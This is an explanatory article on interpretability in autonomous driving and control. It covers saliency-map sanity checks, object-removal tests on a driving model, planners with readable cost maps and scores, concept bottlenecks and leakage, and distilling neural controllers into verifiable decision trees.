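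Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised the network, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same however much of it was random. On one measure of structural similarity, though, Grad-CAM's maps scored about as high as those from the two methods that failed. Two other methods, which multiply the gradient by the image or do something close to it, gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after many layers had been randomised, because it came from the image itself, but the pattern of positive and negative values was lost almost at once.

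In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess the label of a new image, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. Its maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no training and no model, and a person who expects to see the object outlined will find both convincing.

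Defenders of heat maps have mostly argued that the fault lies with a few methods that alter gradients to get sharper pictures. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the random-weight test and found that all methods that leave gradients unmodified respond to it, including DeepLift SHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), all the methods compared passed on a synthetic dataset. Adebayo and colleagues did not present their tests as a verdict on existing methods.

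The reply is fair, but passing the test proves little, because a program that scattered dots over the image at positions calculated from the network's weights would pass easily and explain nothing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed greatly under random weights and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, which does not follow. Adebayo and colleagues did not test VisualBackProp, but part of the result is known from its design, since randomising PilotNet's last three layers cannot affect its maps.

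A stricter check is the deletion test, in which the experimenter deletes the brightest pixels in the heat map first, then the next brightest, and reruns the network each time. If the map is faithful, the output should change faster than when the experimenter deletes pixels at random. According to Bojarski and colleagues, Samek and colleagues used a test of this kind and found LRP better than two older methods, one based on gradients and one on deconvolution. NVIDIA's team therefore chose LRP for comparison with VisualBackProp. But they compared the two sets of maps only by eye, remarking that no standard measure existed, so LRP's result in the deletion test doesn't show that VisualBackProp's maps are faithful.

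Deletion has the same weakness as covering patches with grey, because the network may be reacting to the holes. Effects can also cancel in a steering network. Deleting the left lane line might push the car one way and deleting the right line the other, so deleting both appears to have no effect. Tests can also disagree. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that methods that fail the random-weights test had performed very well on other measures.

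### A tunnel in Breakout

A map can pass all these tests and still mislead people who read too much into it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) looked at how researchers used heat maps to explain agents, programs trained by trial and error to play video games. They found 46 claims based on heat maps in 11 of the 90 papers they reviewed. Researchers had backed only three of these claims with further experiments. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

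Atrey and colleagues then tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Heat maps often light up around a tunnel through the bricks, and observers had inferred that the agent aims for tunnels. If so, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when it moves. They changed the state of the game, so that every image was still one the game could produce. In one version they mirrored only the bricks, and in another they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle. The bright pattern did not follow the tunnel in either version.

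The heat map may have been faithful here, and the agent may have responded to that part of the screen for some reason unconnected with tunnels. The mistake was to infer from "these pixels matter" that "the agent aims at tunnels", which people do without noticing. A bright kerb in one of PilotNet's maps can likewise lead people to infer that the network understands where the road ends. Atrey and colleagues recommend using heat maps to form hypotheses, and then stating each one so that an experiment could refute it.

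### Removing objects from a 2026 driving model

Recent work on driving applies this advice to whole objects. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) report in *What Do They See?* that PixelSHAP, a method published in 2025, attributes outputs to objects instead of pixels but blacks the objects out. They instead used an image generator to paint plausible background over each object. They tested Alpamayo 1, NVIDIA's vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in images and text and outputs planned motion, on 210 street scenes from Boston and Singapore. After each removal, they measured how far the planned trajectory moved on average.

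On average, removing a bus moved the trajectory by 0.66 metres, a truck by 0.51, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Traffic lights therefore mattered far more than their size in the image would suggest. Where the researchers could determine a light's colour, removing a red one moved the trajectory by 0.76 metres and a green one by 0.23. These averages are roughly what one would hope for.

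The results are less reliable for individual scenes. In one, the most influential object was a tennis racket. The model samples its trajectories at random, and when Panda and colleagues ran everything three times with different random seeds, only about 6% of objects kept their rank within a scene. Of those in the top three, about 40% stayed there. They infer that the model rarely relies on a single object, but sampling noise could produce similar changes in rank, especially where many objects have small effects. They also report that removing an object brought the model's best trajectory closer to the human driver's in 49% of cases, which is about what one would expect if removals shifted the trajectory in arbitrary directions.

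The findings are also limited because the model received only a single still image from the front camera, with the inputs from all other cameras set to zero. It could respond quite differently to full video from every side.

Panda and colleagues also compared activations in the model's image encoder, language model, and "trajectory expert", which produces the motion, with and without each object. In the language model, the activations barely differed for the first 15 layers and then diverged, most of all for buses. The typical difference was tiny at the handover from the language model to the trajectory expert.

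Panda and colleagues classified each removal by whether the difference at this handover was above or below its median, and did the same for the change in the trajectory's accuracy. The two classifications matched in about 66% of cases. Unrelated quantities would match in about 50%, so the difference at the handover only weakly predicts an object's effect. In about 17% of cases, the handover hardly changed but the trajectory's accuracy did, which they take as a sign that objects influence the trajectory by another route.

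Their measurements in the image encoder are harder to accept. They report differences of about minus one ten-millionth and conclude that the edited region was more consistent than the original. But their measure, one minus the cosine similarity, can be negative only through rounding error. Rounding errors are about this size, so the measurement probably didn't detect the edit at all.

Even sound measurements of this kind show only that activations changed along with the output. A researcher could test whether they caused the change by using activation patching, which copies the activations from the original run into the run without the object, and checking whether the original trajectory returns. Panda and colleagues mention this technique but report no results from it, and they acknowledge that their tools cannot identify which internal computations were responsible.

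### Where the evidence is and how the network uses it

A heat map is most useful to a developer when it highlights something obviously irrelevant, such as a shadow, a reflection or the car's own bonnet, because the developer then has something to investigate in the training data. Bojarski and colleagues show an example from a sharp bend, where a relative of PilotNet trained on public driving data got the steering-wheel angle wrong by more than 20 degrees and the map highlighted a poor cue. A map that highlights sensible regions is less informative, because the same pixels can carry several kinds of evidence.

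NVIDIA's own team met this problem in 2019. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, report that new versions of PilotNet kept improving in a simulator built from real video but drove less steadily on the road. The simulator shifted recorded images to mimic a slightly different camera position, which distorted anything that stood above the ground. PilotNet had been trained on images shifted in the same way and had learned to steer by the distortions, some of them too subtle for people to see. The in-car monitor included a heat map, but by the team's account, they discovered this because networks trained only to stay in lane made perfect lane changes in the simulator whenever the human driver in the recording had changed lanes.

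To measure the fault, the team recorded the same motorway twice, once with the driver near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. A network without the fault should follow the same path in both simulations. A network scored 50% if it moved half a metre to each side when the human had driven 1 metre to each side. Many networks scored higher. After the team retrained them to aim for the centre of the lane instead of the human's path, the scores fell below 5%. A heat map could highlight a lane line or lamp post for either kind of network, because an object's position and its distortion occupy the same pixels.

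Knowing exactly which objects mattered, and by how much, would still not explain the decision. A second car facing the girl and the guard could have a braking score of 0.1 with neither present, 0.3 with the girl alone, 0.1 with the guard alone and 0.9 with both. The Shapley values would be the same as in the first car, 0.5 for the girl and 0.3 for the guard. But when the girl crosses alone, the first car brakes firmly, with a score of 0.7, while the second barely slows down.

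## Decision: a planner that shows its predictions and costs

Engineers can build a planner that shows how it weighs one option against another, which a heat map cannot do. A team from the University of Toronto and the self-driving unit of Uber, the company that operated the Tempe car, presented an early example in 2019. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that marks the vehicles around the car, predicts where each will be over the next three seconds, and assigns a cost to every place the car could be at each moment. The car takes the path with the lowest cost.

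### How the planner picks a path

The network receives the last ten lidar sweeps and a detailed map showing lanes, stop signs and traffic lights. Shared layers extract features from these and pass them to two branches. One branch outputs a box around each vehicle and predicts the vehicle's future positions. The other outputs the cost map, which has a separate grid for each of seven moments, half a second apart. Each grid reaches about 70 metres ahead and behind and 40 metres to each side, in cells 20 centimetres wide. The cost map contains nearly two million costs, so people inspect it as a coloured picture.

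The planner then samples trajectories that the car could physically drive. Half are straight, a quarter are circular arcs, and a quarter are clothoids, curves that tighten steadily, as when a driver turns the wheel at a constant rate. Each has a constant acceleration between −5 and 5 metres per second squared. The planner looks up the cost of each position on a trajectory, adds the costs together and picks the trajectory with the lowest total:

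$$\mathbf{s}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{s}} \sum_t c^t(\mathbf{s}^t)$$

Here $\mathbf{s}^t$ is the car's position at time $t$ and $c^t$ is the layer of the cost map for that time.

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the lane. The car can brake behind it or pass it in the oncoming lane. The costs below are invented, and the table has three moments instead of seven.

| Trajectory | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Total |
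|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake behind the van | 2 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Pull out around the van | 2 | 4 | 25 | 31 |

The car brakes. The table shows that the costs at the third second led to this choice, and that the car would have pulled out if the cost of doing so at that second had been below 7. The boxes suggest why, since they show an oncoming car that should reach the same spot after three seconds.

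### Learning costs from human driving

Nobody can label the correct cost of a patch of road, so the network learns costs by comparison. For each recorded drive, the training procedure samples other trajectories and adjusts the network so that the human driver's trajectory gets a lower cost than the sampled ones. The required gap grows with a sampled trajectory's distance from the human's path, and is larger still if that trajectory breaks a rule, for example by crossing a red light or hitting another vehicle.

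The boxes need labels, and the team had labels only for vehicles. The girl in Santa Monica would have appeared in the lidar data and might have raised the costs around her, but no box would have shown that the network had detected her.

Zeng and colleagues tested the planner on 1,000 recorded scenarios and compared it with several alternatives:

| Planner | Collisions within 3 s | Distance from the human driver's position at 3 s |
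|---|---|---|
| Neural motion planner | 0.78% | 2.35 m |
| Network that imitates the human's path directly | 1.72% | 1.92 m |
| Same sampling with hand-written costs | 2.21% | 2.99 m |
| Network that receives only the car's own past positions | 1.81% | 2.03 m |

The last network had no information about the road or other vehicles, yet it ended up closer to the human driver's position than the neural motion planner did. Distance from the human's path is therefore a poor measure of safety. The collision figures are more useful, but they cover only collisions with vehicles, and they also come from recordings, in which other vehicles cannot react to the planned path.

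### Costs with names

In the van example, the design does not guarantee that the oncoming car raised the cost to 25, because separate branches produce the boxes and the costs. Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020), three of whom had helped to design the planner, warned in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* that it might ignore its own detections and forecasts.

Their replacement, P3, calculates its costs from named predictions. For each cell of a grid and each half-second up to five seconds ahead, a network predicts the probability that a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian will be there, including some that the sensors cannot see. The safety cost of a trajectory is

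$$f_o = \sum_t \sum_c \big[\, w_c\, o_c(t,0) + w_{cv}\, o_c(t,\lambda)\, v(t) \,\big]$$

where $o_c(t,0)$ is the highest probability of class $c$ in any cell the car would cover at time $t$, $o_c(t,\lambda)$ is the same with a safety margin around the car, $v(t)$ is the car's speed, and the weights $w$ come from training. Further terms add costs for crossing lane boundaries, running red lights, braking harshly and so on.

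Suppose a pedestrian has a 0.3 probability of being in the car's path and a 0.4 probability of being within the margin. If the car is moving at 5 metres a second and the weights are 10 for the path and 2 for the margin, the cost is 10 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.4 × 5 = 7. At half the speed, it would be 5. A reader can attribute all of this cost to the pedestrian, which the older cost map did not allow.

P3's planned path led to a collision within five seconds in 1.78% of test cases, compared with 5.22% for the neural motion planner and 12.29% for a network that imitated human paths. P3 also stayed slightly closer to the human's path than the imitating network did. Sadat and colleagues suggest that P3 did better because it used predictions consistently. But they also gave it smoother forecasts and made it check the car's whole footprint instead of its centre point, so the readable costs may account for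 only part of the improvement.

### From UniAD to trajectory scorers

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents UniAD, a camera-based network with separate modules that track objects, map the road, forecast motion and predict which areas other road users will occupy. The modules exchange "queries", learned lists of numbers that each represent something such as a vehicle or a lane. Engineers can decode the queries into tracks, lanes and forecasts.

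UniAD's planner combines a query for the car itself with a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. It also draws directly on the features of the whole scene to produce a trajectory. A final calculation shifts this trajectory away from areas that the network predicts other road users will occupy. In one comparison, the shift cut the collision rate at three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05%, but moved the plan slightly further from the human driver's path. An engineer can compare the trajectories before and after the shift and see which predicted areas caused it.

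The rest of the plan is harder to trace. Hu and colleagues report a case in which the planned path stayed reasonable even though the tracking module missed some objects. They present this as a benefit, and for safety it is one, but it also means that UniAD's object list, like Waymo's, does not show everything the planner used.

The older idea of choosing among candidates has also survived. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) adapted the cost map to cameras and used it to score 1,000 template trajectories. Several planners from 2025 and 2026 dispense with the map and score each candidate on named qualities. In *SWIFT* (2026), a small network gives every candidate scores between 0 and 1 for avoiding an at-fault collision (NC), staying on the drivable area (DAC), time to collision (TTC), progress (EP) and comfort (C). It combines them as

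$$u = \mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{TTC}+5\,\mathrm{EP}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

and the car follows the candidate with the highest total. With invented scores, the choice at the delivery van could look like this:

| Trajectory | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake behind the van | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Pull out around the van | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

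The car gives up progress and comfort because pulling out risks a collision. If the collision score for pulling out had been above about 0.80, with the other scores unchanged, the car would have pulled out. *Driving on Registers* (2026) also lets engineers change the weights while the system is running, for example to favour progress.

Named scores do not always account for the whole choice. The planner in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) averages each trajectory's named scores with a learned likelihood that has no named parts. The scores also cover only the trajectories that were proposed. *CLOVER* (2026) uses one network to propose trajectories and another to rank them, so the ranking cannot show why a slower, wider path around the van was never proposed.

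### Rudin's argument and the price of readability

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that such decisions should use interpretable models rather than black boxes with explanations added. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it. If a tenth of the explanations are wrong and users can't tell which, they can't rely on any of them. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) summarises her proposal as a rule that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy.

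Rudin disputes the common objection that readable models perform worse. DARPA, the US defence research agency, published a chart that showed accuracy falling as explainability rose, but she points out that it was not based on data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

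Her argument is strongest for data that already consist of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age and number of past crimes. A lidar scan, by contrast, is a cloud of points. For computer vision, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

Driving research includes some like-for-like tests called ablations, in which a team removes one part of a system and retrains the rest.

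| System and measure | Without readable outputs | With readable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural motion planner, collisions within 3 s | 1.42% | 1.40% |
| UniAD, average collision rate over the planned path | 0.77% | 0.43% |

Learning to detect vehicles made almost no difference to the neural motion planner's collision rate, which fell to 0.78% when the team added the training penalty for breaking traffic rules. UniAD benefited much more from its readable outputs, mainly from predicting occupied areas. But when Hu and colleagues attached the same tasks as separate branches, the collision rate rose to 0.94%, higher than with no readable outputs, so how designers connect the outputs to the planner evidently matters.

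A planner can also do well without readable modules. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) presents one that uses neither UniAD's perception modules nor hand-labelled 3D objects. The paper reports that its planner has a collision rate of 0.43% at three seconds, compared with 0.71% for UniAD, and runs 3.4 times as fast. The two systems differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that readable modules made UniAD perform worse.

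Most of these results come from recordings. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes that nobody had demonstrated UniAD in a closed-loop test, where the car's own movements change what it encounters next. Guan and colleagues warn that small mistakes can then take a planner into situations that are rare in its training data, where it makes larger ones.

The ablations also test a weaker claim than Rudin's. They add readable outputs to a planner that can still use everything else, whereas Rudin wants the decision itself to depend on quantities people can read. P3 comes closer to this because its planner works from the occupancy forecasts, the map, the route, the traffic lights and the car's own motion. It had fewer collisions than the earlier, less restricted planner. This is decent evidence that a readable decision stage need not make a car less safe,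 though P3's other improvements make it hard to be sure. P3 is also far from being a fully interpretable car, since its forecasts still come from a neural network that people can't read.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

In a concept bottleneck, one part of the model scores each concept on a list, such as "pedestrian ahead" or "light is red", and another part chooses the action from those scores alone. An engineer can set a score by hand and see whether the action changes. However, the model cannot respond to a fallen tree if no concept on the list describes one.

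This restriction may reduce accuracy. The BDD-OIA dataset labels 22,835 dashcam images with suitable actions from a list of four and reasons from a list of 21. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) compares several models on this dataset using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false labels. A concept bottleneck model scored 0.661 for actions, while the dataset's original model, which has no bottleneck, scored 0.734. CBM-AUC, a bottleneck model with additional concepts that have no human labels, scored 0.704. The extra concepts may have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but they are harder to read. The models also differ in other ways, so the bottleneck may not explain the whole gap.

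Leakage is a subtler problem, in which concept scores carry information about something other than the concepts they are named after. Suppose the list of concepts includes "pedestrian ahead" but nothing about wet roads, and engineers train both parts of the model together to copy human braking. People brake earlier on wet roads, so the model can copy them better if it scores a pedestrian at 0.90 on a dry road and 0.97 on a wet one, and brakes early whenever the score is above 0.95. Both scores correctly indicate a pedestrian, but the difference between them encodes the road surface. An investigator would wrongly conclude that the car braked early because it was more certain about the pedestrian.

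Engineers can block this by rounding each score to 0 or 1, but then the car must treat a half-hidden pedestrian as either certain or absent. They can also train the concept part first, using only the concept labels. Training then no longer rewards encoding the road surface, though the scores may still vary with it by accident. To check, engineers can replace the predicted scores with the correct labels. If the model's decisions get worse, the predicted scores probably contained information besides the concepts.

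P3 could have a similar problem, because its designers trained the forecasts and the planner together. The network could predict a vehicle on an empty patch of road only because this keeps the car away from that patch. Joint training lowered P3's collision rate within five seconds from 1.96% to 1.78%, but either better forecasts or leakage could explain the drop.

### Reasons that follow the action

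A concept bottleneck computes the concepts first and the action from them. The model that Hosseini Azad and colleagues built for BDD-OIA works in the opposite order. It extracts features from the image and computes a probability for each of the four actions. It then passes these probabilities, together with the features, to a branch that scores the 21 reasons. For an image $x$, the output is

$$M(x) = \big(M_a(x),\; M_r(x, M_a(x))\big)$$

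where $M_a$ produces the action and $M_r$ the reason.

Hosseini Azad and colleagues argue that a module must be given a decision before it can explain it. Their reason branch matched the human labels better when it was trained alone and given the correct actions, with an F1 score of 0.607, compared with 0.542 when it received predicted actions.

But the reason has no effect on the action. An engineer could delete the reason branch from the trained model, or make it print "traffic light" for every image, and the model's actions would stay the same. Its reasons are therefore post-hoc explanations, even though they come from the same network as the actions.

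The reasons might still influence the actions indirectly through training, because both branches share earlier layers. If so, the effect is small, since the action score was 0.713 when the team trained the model without reasons and between 0.710 and 0.715 when they included them.

The labels do not make the reasons faithful either. They record what people considered a good reason, and the branch can learn which reasons usually accompany an action. If "stop" often appears with "obstacle: car", the branch can learn that pairing regardless of what made the model stop. In one rainy scene, the model correctly identified an obstacle on the left but also selected a left turn. If the identified obstacle had controlled the action, the model should have ruled out that turn.

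Hosseini Azad and colleagues also propose a joint F1 score, which counts an action and a reason only if both match the labels. Their model scored 0.487, which they interpret as making the correct decision for the correct reason in 48.73% of cases. But an F1 score is not a percentage of cases, and agreement with human labels measures plausibility, not faithfulness. They could test faithfulness by painting the obstacle out of the image and seeing whether the action changes. Their heat maps can't test it, because each map is calculated from an equal mixture of the action and reason outputs.

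### Why the third second costs 25

In the neural motion planner, the costs determine the path. If an engineer changed the 25 in the van example to 3, the total cost of pulling out would fall to 9 and the car would pull out. The cost map is therefore a faithful account of how the planner chose between the two trajectories, but it does not explain why the network assigned a cost of 25.

Only the differences between costs affect the planner's choice. Adding 100 to every cell in the layer for the third second would raise the cost of both trajectories equally and leave the choice unchanged. The network learned these differences by comparing human paths with alternatives. A high cost in a cell may mean that a collision is likely there, or that the drivers in the recordings seldom went there.

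Named costs only partly explain a planner's decision. An engineer who reads P3's costs can tell that a pedestrian contributed 7 points, but not why the network gave a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.03. The engineer also cannot tell why SWIFT gave a collision score of 0.70. Explaining these values requires a post-hoc method, such as a heat map of a single score or a counterfactual question put to the planner.

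In the van example, an engineer could delete the oncoming car from the lidar data and run the network again. If the cost fell from 25 to 3, the oncoming car would be the likely reason for braking. If it stayed at 25, the network might have learned to avoid the oncoming lane altogether, and the autonomous car would wait behind the van even when nothing was coming.

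## Action: neural controllers replaced by decision trees

The controller, which sends commands to brakes or motors, often works from a few measured quantities, such as speed, angle and distance. Engineers already understand these quantities, so replacing a neural network with readable rules is more realistic here than in perception. Engineers often train neural controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to increase its reward.

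In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained decision trees to imitate neural controllers. A decision tree is a set of branching yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the gap under 12 metres?", and each branch ends in an action. Their algorithm, VIPER, is mainly meant to produce controllers that a computer can prove safe. The trees choose actions as well as issuing commands, so they also take over part of the decision stage.

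### How VIPER trains a tree

The obvious method is to record the network driving the car and fit a tree to the recordings. But if the network always brakes early, the recordings never show the car at full speed with a pedestrian 8 metres ahead. A tree that brakes slightly late will soon reach that state and have no example to follow.

An earlier algorithm, DAGGER, solves this by letting the tree take control and then computing what the network would have done in the states the tree reached. VIPER also takes into account how much a mistake in each state would cost:

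1. Run the current controller and record the states it reaches. In the first round this is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Compute the network's action in each state, and add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from all the examples, choosing a state more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
4. Train a new tree on this set.
5. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best in tests.

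The weight of a state $s$ in step 3 is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the future reward if the network stays in control, and $Q(s,a)$ is the future reward if the controller takes action $a$ now and the network takes over afterwards. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible action.

Suppose one round produces 100 examples for a car that can either hold its speed or brake. The rewards are invented.

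| State | Examples | Reward for holding speed | Reward for braking | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Pedestrian 8 m ahead | 2 | 41 | 90 | 49 |

The total weight is 98 × 1 = 98 for the clear road and 2 × 49 = 98 for the pedestrian. Examples with the pedestrian therefore grow from 2% of the data to about half of the new training set. A tree that always holds its speed matches the network in 98% of the original examples but in only about half of the new ones. A question about the distance to the pedestrian now removes most of the error.

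VIPER's weights depend on the network's estimates of future reward, so if the network underestimates the danger of a state, that state gets too little weight. Some networks output only a probability for each action. For these, Bastani and colleagues used the logarithm of the probability as $Q$. The weight then depends on how unlikely the network's least likely action is, which is a less direct measure of harm.

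VIPER was tested on four simulated tasks. In Atari Pong, the controller moves a paddle to return a ball to an opponent, and in a toy version a wall replaces the opponent. In cart-pole, it pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. In half-cheetah, it makes a robot run.

| Task | Nodes in the tree (questions and actions) | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 (maximum) | 200 |
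| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 (maximum) | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 (maximum) | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

DAGGER's decision tree needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, about ten times as many as VIPER's. Even so, VIPER's tree has 385 leaves. A reader can follow any one decision through it in at most 16 comparisons, but hardly anyone could understand the whole tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection to large VIPER trees in general.

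### Why a tree is easier to prove safe

A tree divides all possible states into a limited number of regions and applies one simple rule in each. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle, and a tree with one question decides ten times a second whether to brake. If the gap is 12 metres or less, the car slows by 7 metres per second every second; otherwise it holds its speed. In the worst case, the gap is just over 12 metres at one check, so the car travels another metre before it brakes. It then needs 7.1 metres to stop, which leaves nearly 4 metres. This one calculation covers every starting gap above 12 metres.

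Many neural networks also consist of simple pieces, because each unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its input unchanged. But 100 such units have up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off combinations, each with its own formula, and a proof has to cover or rule out every one.

For a toy version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues wrote the tree and the game's physics as linear inequalities. They used Z3, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula, to search for a game the tree would lose. If no such game exists, the tree cannot lose from the starting positions they considered.

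Z3 found a losing game, even though the tree had played perfectly in tests. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The team traced this to a region where the tree chose a poor action, and added a question at the top of the tree to select a safer action there. Z3 then confirmed that no losing game remained. Each check took less than five seconds.

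The other proofs cover less. The cart-pole proof shows only that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps, under simplified physics. The team also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the pole settles upright rather than just not falling, but neither the network nor the tree that imitated it was stable, even though both had perfect scores. They could prove stability only for a tree that imitated a classical controller calculated from the physics, and only for starting states very close to upright.

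"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" had no model of the physics in Atari Pong, so it could not prove that its decision tree never loses. It instead calculated how far the inputs could change before the tree's action changed, at five randomly chosen states. This took under three seconds per state. Reluplex, a tool for checking neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. However, Reluplex was checking a different network from the one the tree had copied, and these 2018 timings are a poor guide to the difference today.

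These proofs all assume that the tree receives correct inputs. For example, a proof that a car brakes when the gap is 12 metres does not guarantee that it will brake if the perception system measures that gap as 30 metres.

### Replacing the network or describing it

In toy Pong, the tree could lose a game that the original network could not. Bastani and colleagues mention this in a footnote, and add that they could not know whether there were other games the network could lose.

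Once a decision tree has replaced the neural network, the tree produces the actions, so it has in-model transparency, and a proof about the tree is a proof about the controller. If the network stays in control and engineers use the tree only to describe it, the tree is a surrogate and therefore a post-hoc explanation. That explanation can be wrong wherever the tree and the network disagree, and a proof about the tree does not carry over to the network.

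A decision tree can match a network on almost every decision and still differ from it on the dangerous ones. Suppose the two choose the same action in 99.85% of 100,000 recorded decisions. A pedestrian was in the car's path in 200 of the 100,000, and all 150 disagreements are among those 200. If the network braked in all 200 and the tree in only 50, a car that switched to the tree would fail to brake in three-quarters of these cases. If instead the tree braked in all 200 and the network in only 50, a certifier who read the tree would find a clear rule to brake for pedestrians, and might approve a car whose network usually fails to brake for them.

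Bastani and colleagues use an extreme example to show why they weight states. An expert walks left along a row of positions and steps down just before the end to collect a prize. A controller that always walks left matches the expert everywhere on its route except at that one position, but earns nothing. Another controller always walks right, so it does the opposite of the expert almost everywhere, yet it reaches a prize nearly as large.

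*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) also found that closer agreement with a network did not ensure better performance. The experiment copied a network that had learned LunarLander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. A decision tree chose the network's action in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the network's reward. A logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action, chose the network's action in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of its reward.

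Qian and colleagues conclude that reward should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That makes sense for a replacement controller, but agreement should come first for an explanation, because a model that earns twice the network's reward evidently does not accurately describe how the network flies.

Engineers who use a surrogate tree to explain a network can at least check each decision and discard the explanation if the two chose different actions. But the tree and the network can choose the same action for different reasons. For example, a network might brake because of a crossing guard's vest, while the tree that imitates it brakes because a child is close.

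### Trees and programs in newer systems

The trees for LunarLander are readable because their inputs are eight physical quantities. One path checks how fast the craft is descending and rotating, then fires the main engine. Qian and colleagues also tried two Atari games, where the input is a series of images. A neural network compressed the images into 16 numbers, which the trees used as inputs. For two of the three networks trained on Ms. Pac-Man, the trees earned almost exactly the same reward as the originals.

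One path in these trees selects action 7 when feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. The team had a language model turn this path into prose, and it attributed action 7 to feature 13 being above its threshold and the other two being below theirs. This explanation is faithful to the tree but gives a reader no information about the game. The published trees are also cut to three levels, whereas the team measured the performance of the full trees.

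*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a decision tree named inputs by using a concept bottleneck, which scores a robot arm's camera images for concepts such as "bread inside microwave". The tree has at most seven levels and uses the current and previous scores to choose a skill, such as closing the microwave. A separate controller then moves the arm. On average, the system got through 95% of the task of putting away fruit and snacks before its first wrong choice, 85% of heating bread, 95% of preparing a cola and 37% of brewing coffee.

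A general vision-language model that chose the skills directly did worse on all four tasks, and scored only 5% on the coffee task. But Wen and colleagues did not compare the tree with an ordinary network trained on the same demonstrations, so their results do not show how much the readable design reduces performance.

In one case the tree chose to open the microwave when the bread was already inside. The score for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578. When the team set the score to 1, the tree correctly chose to close the door. The tree made the faulty input easy to find, but it was still hard to explain why the image produced that score. The scores may also contain leakage, since the team trained them partly to predict the right skill.

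Engineers can also replace a network with a short program. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) gives an example for a simulated racing car. The program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 (on its own scale) if the car is within 0.001 of the centre of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. It corrects the speed using the current error, the accumulated error and the latest change, much as conventional controllers do.

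Methods that produce such programs usually need a specially designed programming language, which limits what the programs can express (*Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, 2025). In *Program Distillation* (2026), a large language model writes and revises the programs instead. The finished programs run without the language model. They averaged 0.728 on a normalised scale over 27 control tasks, higher than networks trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

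*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a tree of limited depth matched the 100% success rate of the network it was distilled from. The researchers also checked for chattering, or rapid switching between commands, which trees are prone to because their output jumps when an input crosses a threshold. The paper mentions driving only as a possible future use.

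A readable copy can perform worse than the network it imitates. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) reports that, in a simulation based on data from a Belgian offshore wind farm, a neural network cut imbalance costs by 93%, while its readable copy cut them by 82%.

Reinforcement learning can also train the tree directly, as in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022), which uses trees that end in simple linear formulas. This avoids errors from copying a neural controller, but good trees are hard to find because changing one question in the tree changes which states the controller reaches later. *SPOT* (2025) explains that engineers therefore cannot simply optimise a tree on a fixed set of examples.

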